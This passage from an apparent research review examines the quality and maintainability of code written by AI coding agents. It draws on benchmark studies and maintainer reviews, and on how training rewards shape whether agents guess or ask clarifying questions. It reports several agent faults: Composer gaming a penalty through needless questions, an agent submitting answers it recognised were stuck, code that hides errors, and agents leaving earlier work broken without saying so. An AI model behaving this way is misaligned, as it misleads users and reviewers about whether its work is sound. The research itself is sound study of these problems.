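The human version counts visible characters with an existing stdlib function. The agent wrote its own helper to find the boundaries between characters, then counted them. It also added type checks that the reviewer called redundant. After setting `count = breaks.length + 1`, its code checks whether `count` is zero, which can never happen. None of this affects the result, but the next developer still has to read and understand it.

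One advantage of the agent's version is that it goes through the text only once to find the boundaries, while the human version counts the characters first and then goes through the text again. The reviewer estimated that repairing the whole pull request, including adding the missing documentation and tests, would take only 15 minutes.

### Limits of the review

The agents in the 2026 study had one attempt at each task and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their changes. METR therefore doesn't present the gap as a limit on what the models can do, and expects that better prompts and better use of the agents would solve many of the quality problems. This is plausible for rules the agent didn't know, such as a project's documentation style. Kadam's finding that a general request for good quality led to more problems suggests that the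 instructions would have to be specific.

The review also differed from normal practice. The patches applied to old versions of the projects, so the maintainers had no automatic checks of tests and formatting and had to rely on being told that the patches had passed. They judged old issues by today's standards. The researchers asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents, and removed leftover debugging files from the patches.

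The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects and uses one set of software for running the agents. The newest model it tests is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since surpassed. Maintainers' standards may also change as agents write and review more of the code.

The study also can't show that training on tests caused the faults. METR compared finished code from five released models and had no control over their training. A gap between test results and maintainers' decisions would appear even if the reward had no effect on style, because tests don't measure everything maintainers care about. Maintainers sent back about a third of the human-written changes, even though all of them had passed the tests, and training rewards can't explain those rejections.

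The agents did worse than that, but they had no chance to revise. In its 2025 post, METR suggested that training on automatic scores might make models better at work that programs can score than at other work. To test this, maintainers could blindly review code from two copies of one model trained with different rewards.

### Tests that fail good code

METR's study is mostly about tests that are too lenient. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that tests in the same benchmark can also be too strict. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers checking each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, and in 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that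 the description didn't mention.

In one task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't include that name, and a correct solution doesn't need to use it. An agent that chooses another name fails before the tests check what its code does. In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, the original pull request fixed three bugs. The tests check all three fixes, but the description given to the agent covers only one of the bugs.

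The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that o3 found hard. It amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, and the tasks OpenAI didn't audit may include more flawed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

This matters for METR's result because the researchers counted every patch that failed the tests as one maintainers would refuse. They had maintainers review 31 failing patches, covering 27 issues, and found that only one of the issues had a valid patch that failed the tests. But they hadn't picked these patches at random.

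Suppose that on 16% of the tasks every agent wrote a valid patch that failed the tests, and that maintainers would have merged such patches as often as those that passed (about 37% of the time). By a rough calculation, the maintainers' score would rise by 6 points, or 9 after the adjustment. Even under this generous assumption, the gap would still be considerable, at about 15 points instead of 24.

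Another reason OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified was its finding that several companies' models could recall parts of the tasks and their solutions from training. It recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. Some of their tests are too strict, and others check too little of the requested feature, so incomplete solutions can pass. This second problem was the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human check found it in 4.1%.

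Both figures are far below the half of passing patches that METR's maintainers would refuse. The benchmarks differ, and auditors judge only whether the tests check the requested behaviour, while maintainers can refuse code even when it behaves exactly as requested. Better tests would remove some refusals for wrong behaviour but few for poor quality.

It can also be hard to say whether a test is unfair. One of METR's 2025 tasks was to add support for type aliases, which are alternative names for a data type, to Hypothesis. The agent's patch failed two tests because it didn't apply special rules that users had registered for an alias. The request didn't mention such rules, but a maintainer had commented that aliases should work much like a neighbouring feature. An experienced contributor would probably have read that feature's code and noticed that the rules were needed. In its second audit,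 OpenAI tried to distinguish between missing requirements that an agent could work out from nearby code and those that it could only guess.

### Newer models

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a repeat of METR's review with current models. It is a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote their standards down as criteria, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that the maintainer would refuse any patch that fails them. Tests check the code's behaviour, and a language model judges its quality. No maintainer reads the patches in ordinary scoring, so the result depends on how well the criteria capture the maintainer's judgement.

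In one task, every warning that a program prints had to go through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. Both currently print to the same place, so the user sees the same text either way. But if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of these warnings will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. No test of the current output could detect this problem, but it was a blocker under the maintainer's criteria.

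In October 2026, the best models on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) were Claude Opus 5.5 with 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. These are average scores, not acceptance rates. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all can still lose points for lesser faults, so Opus 5.5 must have passed every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts.

The benchmark also has no human baseline like METR's 68%, and human-written changes might not score 100%. In 80% of the tasks, the benchmark's reference solution differs from the change the project merged. The tasks are also larger and harder than METR's, so the scores can't show whether the gap between passing tests and getting maintainers' approval has narrowed. The Decoder reported that Joel Becker, one of METR's researchers, said on X that even large gaps close quickly at the current pace of progress.

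Maintainers' accounts point to real but uneven improvement. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the pull requests to SwiftTerm, a terminal library, now involve AI. Within about a year, the fixes went from plainly wrong to roughly right. The database project DataFusion had about 500 open pull requests by mid-October, up from about 300 in the summer. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, DataFusion maintainer Lamb (2026) still reports much AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. Neither maintainer reviewed the code blind, and a flood of careless contributions is better evidence of how people use the models than of the best code a model can write.

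A maintainer's approval is also an imperfect standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 changes that coding agents had written to make programs faster and maintainers had merged. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload.

Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and 5,044 by people in the same projects. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. If 10% of the human changes needed a fix, for example, about 15% of the agents' would. The agents may have worked on different kinds of task, which could explain some of the difference. The agent that wrote the original change also wrote the fix in about 70% of cases.

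## Agents extending earlier code

Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how hard code is to build on by giving agents existing code and asking them to add to it. Earlier agent code might make this harder because it is untidy or because it contains a bug nobody has noticed. None of these studies varied the reward used in training, so they can show how agents' code affects later work but not whether the reward causes those effects.

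### A search tool that keeps growing

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight stages called checkpoints (196 checkpoints in total). The agent starts with an empty folder and a description of the first version. At each later checkpoint it gets a new description and its own code, but no record of its earlier sessions. It never sees the tests. The descriptions specify only the program's inputs and required outputs, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

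One of the problems is a tool for searching source code:

1. Search Python files for exact text or for regular expressions (patterns that describe text).
2. Add JavaScript and C++.
3. Search by structure, so that the pattern `print($X)` finds calls to `print` whatever the argument is.
4. Add selector rules and automatic fixes.
5. Add Go, Rust and Java.

At the first checkpoint, an agent might check for `.py` inside the search loop. It could also keep a table of languages and handle each one through the same interface, which takes a little longer. Both versions pass the first tests. By the fifth checkpoint, the tool has to combine six languages with several kinds of rule. The version with the table mostly needs a new entry and a parser for each language, while the other needs changes in many places.

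The quick version is a reasonable choice, since the agent doesn't know what will come next. But the first description does contain a hint, because every search rule has a list of languages even though Python is the only one allowed. In one published solution, a single function had grown to 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint and contained most of the program's decision logic.

### Measuring untidy code

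Orlanski and colleagues added two measures of untidiness, both between 0 and 1. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. For example, checking that a list isn't empty before adding its contents to another list is wasteful because adding an empty list does nothing.

Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions. Each function has a mass,

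$$\text{mass} = CC \times \sqrt{\text{lines}}$$

where $CC$ is its cyclomatic complexity. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a small search tool might have three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the files | 16 | 100 | 160 |
| Read the rules | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| Print the results | 4 | 25 | 20 |

Only the first function is above the limit, so erosion is 160 divided by 200, or 0.8. If the agent splits that function into two with complexities of 8 and 9, the program makes the same decisions, but erosion falls to 0. The limit matters less in a program with many functions, but the measure still depends heavily on how the code is divided into functions.

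### Three quarters of the programs got worse

None of the 15 models in the study completed every checkpoint of any problem. The strict score counts a checkpoint only if the program passes that checkpoint's tests and those of all earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict score, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8%). Counting only each checkpoint's new tests, it passed 55 (28.1%). In almost half of those 55, its program failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint.

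Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7, partly because the programs gained features. But the average complexity of each program's most complex function also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

Claude Opus 4.7's solution to a problem called forge is an extreme case. At the first checkpoint, its `main()` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it read the user's options with a standard Python tool. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent had replaced the standard tool with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two almost identical branches, such as one for `--role X` and one for `--role=X`. One small helper function could have replaced all fourteen. By the formula above, the mass of `main()` grew from about 80 to about 1,425.

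For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects:

| | Agents' programs | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose over time | 75.5% | 68% |

The agents' code was therefore 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose. Hobby projects scored about the same as famous ones, so the difference doesn't come only from comparing agents with the best programmers.

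The comparison is still loose because the human projects weren't attempts at the same 36 problems. A new command-line tool may well have an oversized `main()` no matter who writes it. Erosion in the agents' code also grew five times as fast per step, but that is hard to interpret because one new feature changes the average of a 500-line program far more than that of a 50,000-line library. A high score doesn't always mean neglect either. The Transformers library scores 0.45 for verbosity because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Scikit-learn, whose maintainers took part in METR's review, has above-average erosion (0.41).

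### Better instructions and newer models

Orlanski and colleagues also tried two longer prompts on three GPT models. One listed habits to avoid, such as huge functions and long if/else chains, and the other asked for a plan before any code. The list reduced untidiness more. With it, GPT 5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21, which is near or below the human averages. (The paper's abstract speaks of a reduction of up to a third, which fits verbosity but understates the change in erosion.)

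This list named specific faults, unlike the general request for quality that Kadam tested. But the two measures count many of the same faults, so the scores may have improved more than the code did.

The prompts had little effect on the rate of decline, which stayed at about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint on average. The one exception was GPT 5.4, whose code got tidier over time when it was given the list of habits. Starting with tidier code still helps, because the code stays tidier if it declines at the same rate. But the list may also lower strict scores. GPT 5.5's fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the list, or 11 fewer checkpoints, while GPT 5.3 Codex's didn't change. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance could explain part of the drop.

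Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, had results for several newer models by late November 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons.

| Model and effort setting | Strict score | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
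| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The best strict score has hardly moved, even though these models are much stronger on other benchmarks. Their code is less verbose in most cases, and GPT 6 Astra's lowest verbosity score is below the human average. At higher effort, the code was tidier, but Opus 5.5 solved slightly fewer checkpoints. The leaderboard doesn't list the prompt for each run, and its three entries for GPT 5.4 match the paper's runs with three different prompts, so some of the differences between models could come from the prompts.

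### The same task on human and agent code

In SlopCodeBench, a late checkpoint may be hard because the request is hard or because the earlier code is bad. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes with a method called CodeThread. The researchers take a task from an existing benchmark and delete the bodies of the relevant functions in the project, leaving their names and parameters. An agent writes the missing code from a description. They keep its version only if it passes all the tests that the human code passed and hasn't already solved the benchmark task by accident. The same model then attempts the benchmark task twice, once on the human code and once on the agent's.

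The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the model built on agent code. It covers the 406 tasks for which all four models had produced a valid first version. (The number of tasks in each row follows from the published percentages.)

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
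| SWE-bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

The models did worse on agent code in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The largest gap, 13.1 points, is fairly reliable because it reflects a difference of 34 tasks. GPT-5's 12.5-point gap on FeatBench reflects a difference of only two tasks, and each gap on SWE-bench Multilingual reflects only one. Averaged over all four models and all 406 tasks, the gap is about 5.5 points.

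Patel and colleagues then looked for the cause in 405 cases where only one of the two attempts succeeded. They measured the inherited code with four static metrics, which can be computed without running the code: cyclomatic complexity, a similar measure that penalises nesting, Halstead volume and the number of lines. None of the four helped predict which attempt would succeed.

A change in how the agent's version checked its input or handled errors multiplied the odds that only the attempt on human code would succeed by 1.83. For example, odds of 3 to 2 (60%) would rise to about 11 to 4 (73%). The number of lines added in the second step and the difficulty of the task also mattered, but all the factors together explained only a small part of the outcomes.

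In one TypeScript project, the agent rewrote part of a menu and marked an option as disabled, which the human version didn't do. All the existing tests passed. In the next task the agent marked a new option as disabled too, and all nine tests for that task failed because clicking no longer opened a dialog box. In a C program, the human-written function stopped and reported failure when a command went wrong, but the agent's version printed certain errors and carried on, which caused the next task to fail.

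A language model reviewed 262 cases in which only the attempt to extend human code had succeeded and the agent's first version differed meaningfully from the human one. It traced the failed test to that difference in 54 cases (20.6%), so most of the disadvantage remains unexplained.

The design also favours human code because developers wrote the tests for the second task with the human version in mind. A reasonable difference in the agent's version can therefore cause a failure. A new human programmer would face the same problem, but such a failure isn't quite the same as the code being hard to maintain.

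### Failures that agents inherit

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, used longer sequences and found a clearer pattern. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. An agent attempts the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own. The study covers five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, giving 1,996 pairs of attempts.

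All ten combinations solved fewer of the later tasks when they built on their own changes, by 5.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). At the first change, where both attempts start from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so chance is unlikely to explain the later drop. If the tests for earlier changes must also pass, the success rate falls from 33.6% to 19.6%.

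Pan and colleagues then separated the pairs according to whether the agent's own earlier code passed the tests for the earlier changes:

| Agent's earlier code | Pairs | All tests pass, starting from developers' code | All tests pass, starting from agent's code | Difference on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

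About 90% of the lost tasks come from the first row. When the agent's earlier code passed its tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code.

"Fails earlier tests" covers more than damage to features that used to work. In 28% of these cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. In another 26%, the failures involved missing names or functions with the wrong parameters. The largest group, 38%, was code that ran but gave wrong results. Much of the inherited problem is therefore earlier work that the agent never finished or got wrong, without being told. In ordinary use, someone would probably notice a missing feature and send a follow-up request before asking for the next one.

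Agents almost never repaired such failures on their own, and sometimes repeated them in new code. In a library for reading lists of code changes, Claude Code (running a DeepSeek model) had to let users pass in text directly. Its code dropped the line endings when it split the text into lines, so the hidden tests failed. In the next task, the agent found its own code, reused the same method in another function and failed again. It solved that task when it started from the developers' version instead.

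### Untidy structure or hidden breakage

When agents extend their own code, the evidence suggests that hidden breakage causes more of the later problems than untidy structure does. In SlopCodeBench, erosion had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (−0.018) and a weak one with how much that checkpoint cost (0.167). The number of lines predicted both better (−0.212 and 0.502). Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including size and complexity, and found none linked to failure on the next task. But they had only 36 such failures to examine, and simpler earlier code was associated with unexpected successes.

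CodeThread's results can be reconciled with this, even though the models did worse on agent-written code that had passed every existing test. Of the 89 tasks lost overall, 70 come from SWE-bench Pro, where changes are larger and involve more files. On the other three benchmarks the average gap is only about 3 points. SWE-Maintain's results don't rule out a gap of that size. For the new task alone, on code that passed the earlier tests, its 95% interval includes a disadvantage of up to about 4 points. The clearest cause that Patel and colleagues found was altered behaviour that no existing test checked, which is also a form of hidden breakage.

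These results don't show that untidy code is harmless, however. The typical change in SWE-Maintain affects one file and 17 lines, and half the projects have fewer than 1,750 lines. The code's structure has little time to deteriorate over three such small changes.

One of its cases shows how poor structure can cause breakage later. Claude Code had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The developer had defined `xrange` once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only where the task required. Both versions passed the tests for this task and the next. Then code from later in the project's history used `xrange` again, and the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests. As with the copied tax rate, one shared definition would have covered uses that nobody had thought of yet.

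The maintainers in all three benchmarks are also agents. Patel and colleagues considered having people extend the agents' code but would have had to recruit too many developers. A model can read a 240-line function in seconds, while a person may need an hour to understand it. Erosion could therefore matter a lot to a human team even if it hardly affects the next agent.

During training, developers could catch some hidden breakage by adding tests from earlier or related tasks to a test-based reward, but to reward good structure they would have to measure the structure itself.

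### AI-written code in real projects

Public projects contain years of real follow-up work, but conclusions about agents' code depend on how researchers count that work. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects to test whether later commits changed agents' lines sooner than humans' lines. Agents had opened slightly more than half of the pull requests. The researchers repeated the analysis in 88 ways.

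Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, generally lasted longer than human code. In their main earlier analysis, a line from such an agent was 24% less likely to be changed at any given moment than a human line in the same project. For Devin, which works more independently, the method decided the result. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was changed sooner. Only 3 did when they allowed for the fact that lines in one project often change together. (If someone deletes a file of 1,000 lines, that is one decision, not a thousand.)

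Rahman and colleagues also applied the designs of five published studies to their own data, and changing a single choice altered the result of each. Any single figure on this subject should therefore be treated with caution, including Barnett's finding that agents' changes needed fixes more often. Survival is also as ambiguous as Cursor's Keep Rate. A commit that someone later undoes is a more direct sign of trouble. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that Claude Code's commits were undone 32% less often than human ones, although people may give agents the safer tasks.

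The 302,600 AI commits that Liu and colleagues examined introduced 432,748 code smells and fixed 439,817, so by this count they left the projects very slightly tidier. But they introduced more security problems than they fixed, and more errors that can make a program fail. This fits the view that broken behaviour is the bigger problem, but automatic checkers mostly find small things like unused variables and can't measure how easy a design is to extend. The study also has no human commits for comparison.

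The most common code smell, with 41,374 cases, was code that catches every kind of error at once. In ArchiveBox, a program for saving web pages, Claude Code added lines that silently ignored any failure to load a metadata file. Another commit fixed this within hours. Checkers classify such code as untidy, but it can also hide failures from whoever works on the program next. Patel and colleagues linked similar changes in error handling to failures on later tasks.

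## Asking a clarifying question or guessing

Many requests leave details unspecified. A user might ask an assistant to remove duplicate customers from a list without saying whether two people with the same name but different email addresses are duplicates. The assistant can ask a clarifying question before it writes any code, or it can guess. A wrong guess becomes part of the program, where it may go unnoticed until somebody builds on it. Whether a model learns to ask depends partly on how training rewards questions. Composer, for example, began to ask needless questions when doing so let it avoid a penalty.

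### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the right program is worth 1 to the user and a wrong guess costs $L$. The guess is right with probability $p$. A question costs the user $k$, and the answer then always leads to the right program. On average, the two choices are worth

$$\text{guess: } p - (1-p)L \qquad \text{ask: } 1 - k$$

so asking is better when

$$(1-p)(1+L) > k$$

The left side is the chance of a wrong guess times the user's resulting loss, which is the value of the missing program plus the damage. With $p = 0.7$ and $L = 0.5$, a guess is worth 0.55 on average, so asking is better if $k$ is below 0.45.

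The damage depends mostly on how soon the user notices the mistake. These values are invented:

| What the assistant has to guess | Chance of being right | Cost of a wrong guess | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| A button's colour, which the user sees at once | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| The order of the rows in a report | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Which customers to delete | 0.7 | 2 | 0.90 |
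| Which customers to delete, after finding a similar rule elsewhere in the project | 0.95 | 2 | 0.15 |

The last row shows that reading the project's code can make a question unnecessary.

In practice, an answer doesn't guarantee the right program. If it raises the chance of success from $p$ to $p'$, asking is better when $(p'-p)(1+L) > k$. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the value of a question as the best expected result with the answer minus the best expected result without it. A question about a clear but difficult request, like the one in the Composer example, therefore has no value.

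### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guesses

Now suppose training ends at the model's first answer and gives a reward of 1 if the code passes its tests. A question contains no code, so it gets 0, while the guess in the example gets 0.7 on average. Even a guess with a 1% chance of passing gets 0.01 on average, which is more than 0. This reward doesn't include the damage from a wrong guess or the inconvenience of a question, so the model learns to guess even when the user would much prefer to answer a question.

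*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a right answer to a factual question earns 1 and everything else earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, including SWE-bench, grade this way, and the paper notes that such grading gives no credit for asking for clarification.

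Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the task, deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. As with Cursor's Tab model, answering then has a positive expected score only if $p$ is above $t$. They would add such thresholds to existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, because a separate test of honesty has little influence if all the well-known benchmarks reward guessing.

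Reward models that favour a confident tone can also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that these models can score a plausible made-up answer above an admission of doubt.

One objection to applying this argument to code is that the proof by Kalai and colleagues doesn't fully cover clarifying questions. They say that ambiguous requests fall outside their definition of an error. Another is that a question, unlike "I don't know", can lead to an answer and then to a program that passes. If training continues after the question and the tests run at the end, the same pass/fail reward can favour asking, so the problem lies partly in where training stops.

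Models may also guess because their training gave them no practice at asking. For example, Qwen filters out tasks with unclear descriptions, which are the ones where a question would help. In that case, a better reward would achieve little unless developers also added ambiguous tasks and someone to answer the questions.

A third objection is that guessing often serves the user well. People sometimes find out what they want only when they see a draft, and reading a quick draft can be less trouble than answering five questions. This objection is reasonable for the button but less so for the deleted customers, where nobody would notice the mistake by looking at a draft.

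Kalai and colleagues give a proof and survey benchmarks, but they didn't train models under different grading rules. For coding, the evidence has to come from experiments in which an agent can ask clarifying questions.

### Tasks that nobody can pass by guessing

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks, half of them software changes and half database queries. Each has three to five gaps, such as a missing value, a vague instruction or contradictory requirements. In one task, for instance, the agent is asked to handle part of a version number "appropriately", without being told whether to remove it or convert it. The agent can ask questions of a simulated human, a language model that gives a stored answer if the question concerns one of the gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

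The researchers tested four leading models from early 2026 and counted a task as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When given all the information, the models passed 67% to 85% of the software tasks. When they had to ask for the missing parts, they passed 1% to 9%. No model asked about more than 37% of the gaps in these tasks.

The collapse in pass rates exaggerates the underlying weakness, because an agent has to close every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking. The benchmark is a good test of whether agents notice gaps, but it can't show how often a guess would have been good enough in ordinary work.

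The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes did. In 45% of the cases that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Training that rewarded finished answers and never rewarded stopping would be expected to produce this behaviour. But Trinh and colleagues did not control how the companies trained these models, so this explanation is also a guess.

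Some gaps become visible only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the description.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

Training can continue past the question if something answers it. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, used a simulated user, the model GPT-4o-mini with a hidden goal. For each reply that the trained model might give, the simulated user carries on the conversation for a few turns. The reward for the reply depends on how that conversation turns out:

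$$R = \text{result} - \min(\lambda \cdot \text{tokens}, 1) + \text{judge's score}$$

For code, the result is whether the final program passes its tests. The middle term penalizes the tokens the user has to read and write, weighted by $\lambda$, and an AI judge adds a score for how engaging the conversation was. A question can now raise the reward through the program it leads to, and the token penalty acts as $k$, the penalty for asking.

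In one of their examples, the choice of reward changed which reply scored higher. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words with NLTK, a Python library for processing language. One reply is a program that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks about the user's preferences first. The program scored higher on a reward for the helpfulness of the single reply. Both replies scored zero on a reward for correctness, since the program was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored clearly higher on the reward for the simulated conversation.

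In this case the guess also made the code longer, because it added unrequested steps that the user has to find, understand and delete.

Wu and colleagues trained four variants of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. On coding problems, the original model passed 9.3% of the time. A prompt that encouraged questions raised this to 11.0%, and the trained variants reached 11.7% to 14.0%. Conversations also got shorter, from about 1,590 tokens to between 1,310 and 1,350. The gains were small, and the model still failed most of the time.

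The study is weaker evidence for the value of looking ahead. Wu and colleagues found that rewards for the simulated conversation worked better than rewards for the next reply, but they compared the two only for writing documents. Nobody trained a coding version with the next-reply reward, so the improvement on code could also come from other parts of the training.

Training on conversations also led to some needless clarifying questions. The researchers took a variant trained on coding and tested it on a different task, answering questions about a text. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model, but it also did so on 28% of the clear ones, up from about 10%.

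Pranav M R and colleagues report a much larger effect, but for image generation, not code. They hid up to 15 details from a description of a photograph and trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to recover them by questioning a simulated user. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the model's final description. When the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% afterwards. Without any questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the training improved its questions and not its guesses.

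This method would need changes to work for code, because one wrong assumption may make a program fail all its tests, whereas an image with one wrong detail is still mostly right. The trained model also stopped asking questions too soon when it could decide when to stop, and it recovered 7 to 13 points less as a result.

### Charging for bad questions

If training continues after the model asks a question but the reward doesn't penalize asking, the reward has the opposite fault. It encourages the model to ask any question with the slightest chance of helping, however much trouble that causes the user. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training the same model with and without a penalty for questions.

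The main coding task was to find the functions that a bug fix would have to change. The agent, built on the 36-billion-parameter model Seed-OSS, could read the project but not edit it. It got a vague version of the bug report and could question a simulated user who had the precise version. Questions that the user could answer from the precise report counted as easy and carried no penalty. The penalty was 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to inspect code or documentation. If all the questions were easy, the agent got a bonus of 0.05. It also earned rewards for the task itself and for respecting the user's preferences about how to communicate, such as asking only at the beginning.

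| Reward in training | Score for finding the functions | Sessions with little effort for the user |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before this training) | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task and preferences, no charge for questions | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Task and preferences, with the charge | 56.3 | 75.6% |

The middle column shows F1, which combines the share of the agent's named functions that were correct with the share of all correct functions that it named.

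The last two rows differ only in the penalty and bonus for questions, so they are good evidence that the reward changed how the agent asked. Without the penalty, the agent asked more and more questions that the user couldn't easily answer. As expected, the penalty improved the right-hand column, which measures nearly the same thing. More usefully, it did not make the agent worse at the task.

Unlike the flat penalty considered for Composer, this penalty depends on how much trouble a question causes. The task reward includes the benefit of an answer, so the total reward approximates the comparison in the formula. The trained agent asked at least one question about every vague report, up from half of them before training, and still asked few questions about precise ones.

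Sun and colleagues then tested the agent on 100 tasks where it had to write the fix. With vague reports, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. With precise reports, it fell slightly, from 55.8% to about 53%. Asking questions therefore made up for only part of what the vague reports left out.

The researchers also recruited 33 people with programming experience to work with the agents. Participants rated the trained agent 3.75 on average, compared with 3.45 for the untrained one and 3.79 for GPT-5. They found the number of questions about right in 79% of the trained agent's sessions. But the trained agent resolved 71% of the problems, hardly more than the untrained agent's 70%, while GPT-5 resolved 85%. Participants also reported more demanding questions from the trained agent than from the other two, so the simulation evidently understated how tiring some questions are.

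Trinh and colleagues used a simpler reward to train Qwen3 32B. The reward was 0.3 for a question about one of the gaps and −0.1 for a question that was irrelevant or repeated. Leaving aside a further reward at the end for the share of gaps found, asking raises the expected reward if the question's chance of being useful is more than $0.1/(0.3+0.1)$, or one in four. Cursor's simplified example for Tab has the same threshold. After training, the model asked more useful questions and fewer useless ones, and it passed more tasks, although the reward didn't depend on passing. Training on database queries also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa.

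### Fewer questions with the same result

A reward can also depend on the questions themselves. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained Clariti, a separate 8-billion-parameter module that only asks questions, and left the coding to an unchanged agent. Clariti asks all its questions in one round before the coding starts.

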